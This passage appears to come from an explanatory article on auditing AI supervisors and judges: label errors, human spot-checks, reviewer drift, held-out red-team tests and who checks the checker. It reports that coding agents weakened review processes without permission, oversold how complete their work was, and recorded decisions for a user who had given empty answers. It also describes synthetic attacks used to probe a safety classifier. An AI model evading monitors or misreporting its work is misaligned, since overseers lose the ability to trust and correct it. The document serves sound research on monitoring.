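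Wrong labels can distort the results even more. MALT has another 8,229 runs that METR presumes are harmless but hasn't reviewed, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. Suppose someone used these runs to measure the false-alarm rate of a supervisor that catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The mislabelled runs it caught would count as false alarms, so its measured rate would be about 10%. METR avoids this by reporting its monitors' results only on the reviewed runs.

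When errors are rare, it is better to have people check some of the flags. If staff read a random sample of 400 of the 5,850 flagged replies and judge them correctly, they will find about 62 bad ones. The company can then estimate that 15% of its flags are right, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. After allowing for the 10% of bad replies that the supervisor misses, it can estimate that between about 0.8% and 1.2% of all replies are bad. Those 400 labels are more informative than 1,000 labels on known-good replies, because the company no longer has to infer how many of the flags are false.

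*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows how much of this work goes into checking flags. The study used Claude Opus 5 to judge 8,600 real coding sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset and the researchers' own work. In the public data, it found severe monitor evasion, where the agent weakened a review process without permission, in 1.9% of sessions, and severe overselling, where the agent made its work sound more complete or better tested than it was, in 1.8%. In one session, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent recorded a decision for each as if the user had made it.

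The researchers tried the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, read the cases it labelled severe and compared its verdicts with a small set of their own labels. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue that the behaviour was absent in each severe case before deciding whether the flag should stand, and revised the instructions after reading the disagreements. This extra check was sensible because even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean that only about 1% of sessions really involved severe monitor evasion. But it covered only flagged sessions, so it couldn't find those the judge had missed.

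### When the measurements go out of date

The company has to repeat these measurements when the cases, the reviewers, the deployed model or the supervisor changes.

Reviewers' accuracy can change within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of cancer-free mammograms they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an online image-labeling dataset who had passed the attention checks but were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session.

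Their remedy is a routing model that uses the expert's recent accuracy to send fewer cases to someone who is tiring. It did better than standard methods on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated. The selective labels problem appears here too, because the system can measure the expert's accuracy only on cases it sends them. Between those cases, it has to rely on the most recent result.

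If the reviewers' standards drift, a stable supervisor can look as if it has changed. The customer-reply company could guard against this by including the same old replies, with settled labels, in every audit. Because those replies stay the same, a change in how the staff or the supervisor judges them shows which of the two has changed. If neither changes but the audit finds more errors, the new replies are probably different from the old ones.

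Netflix repeats its human check every week. Kong and colleagues describe a sample of about 300 explanations, including some the judge passed at once, some it passed after revision and some it rejected for good. The sample favours new titles, where changes are likely to appear first. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct.

Netflix then scores the judge and each rater against the majority. The judge has to satisfy

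judge's score ≥ raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

Suppose three raters match the majority on 86%, 90% and 94% of the explanations. Their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so a judge that scored below 82%, two standard deviations under the average, would trigger an alert. In a week with harder explanations, the raters disagree more and the limit falls, so the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find difficult. The drawback is that careless rating lowers the limit too.

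The judge stayed within the limits in every weekly sample during the five-week trial, so Netflix hasn't yet had to use its procedure for retuning a judge that drifts. But the raters found problems that the scores didn't show. Some comparisons between stand-up specials relied on shared tags even though the shows came from very different cultures, and some explanations met every essential criterion but were still confusing. When such a problem recurs, Netflix rewrites the guidelines for both the raters and the judges.

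### Tests the developer hasn't seen

A developer that fixes a supervisor and then repeats the same test can't tell whether the supervisor has improved generally or only on those examples. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

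The new version caught about half of the attacks that had got past the old one and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.

The 2% is a reason to rerun old tests after every change, since a fix for one kind of attack can reopen another. A held-out test loses its value once the developer uses its results to make fixes. The customer-reply company could have one person keep a set of bad replies hidden from everyone working on the supervisor, and replace any replies the company uses to improve the supervisor.

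### Who checks the checker?

A third model could check the supervisor, but then someone would have to check that model too. Netflix had this problem with the model that decides whether its judges' reasons match people's. Kong and colleagues had people make the same decision on 300 pairs of reasons, and the model agreed with them 98.6% of the time. The model and the judges it checks come from the same family and may share errors, but people, rather than a fourth model, provide the final check.

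Human reviewers miss some mistakes, so their labels can be wrong too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training can concentrate the mistakes of AI agents doing safety research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training on a supervisor's scores similarly favours the outputs that the supervisor misjudges. Labelling more outputs in the same way wouldn't expose the mistakes that human reviewers miss. To find those, the reviewers would need more time per case, better evidence or a different kind of check.

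One way to check the supervisor is to look at later outcomes, such as a customer complaint, a bounced refund or a code change that breaks something in production. These provide evidence without anyone having to predict whether the output was good. But outcomes arrive late, and some errors never produce one. For example, a customer who is owed $84.60 will probably complain about getting $8.46 but may not complain about getting $846.

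The company can catch both mistakes with a mechanical test that recalculates each refund from the order record and the written policy, then compares the result with the amount paid. No calculation can show whether a reply misled a customer about what the company would do next, so people still have to read a sample of the replies.
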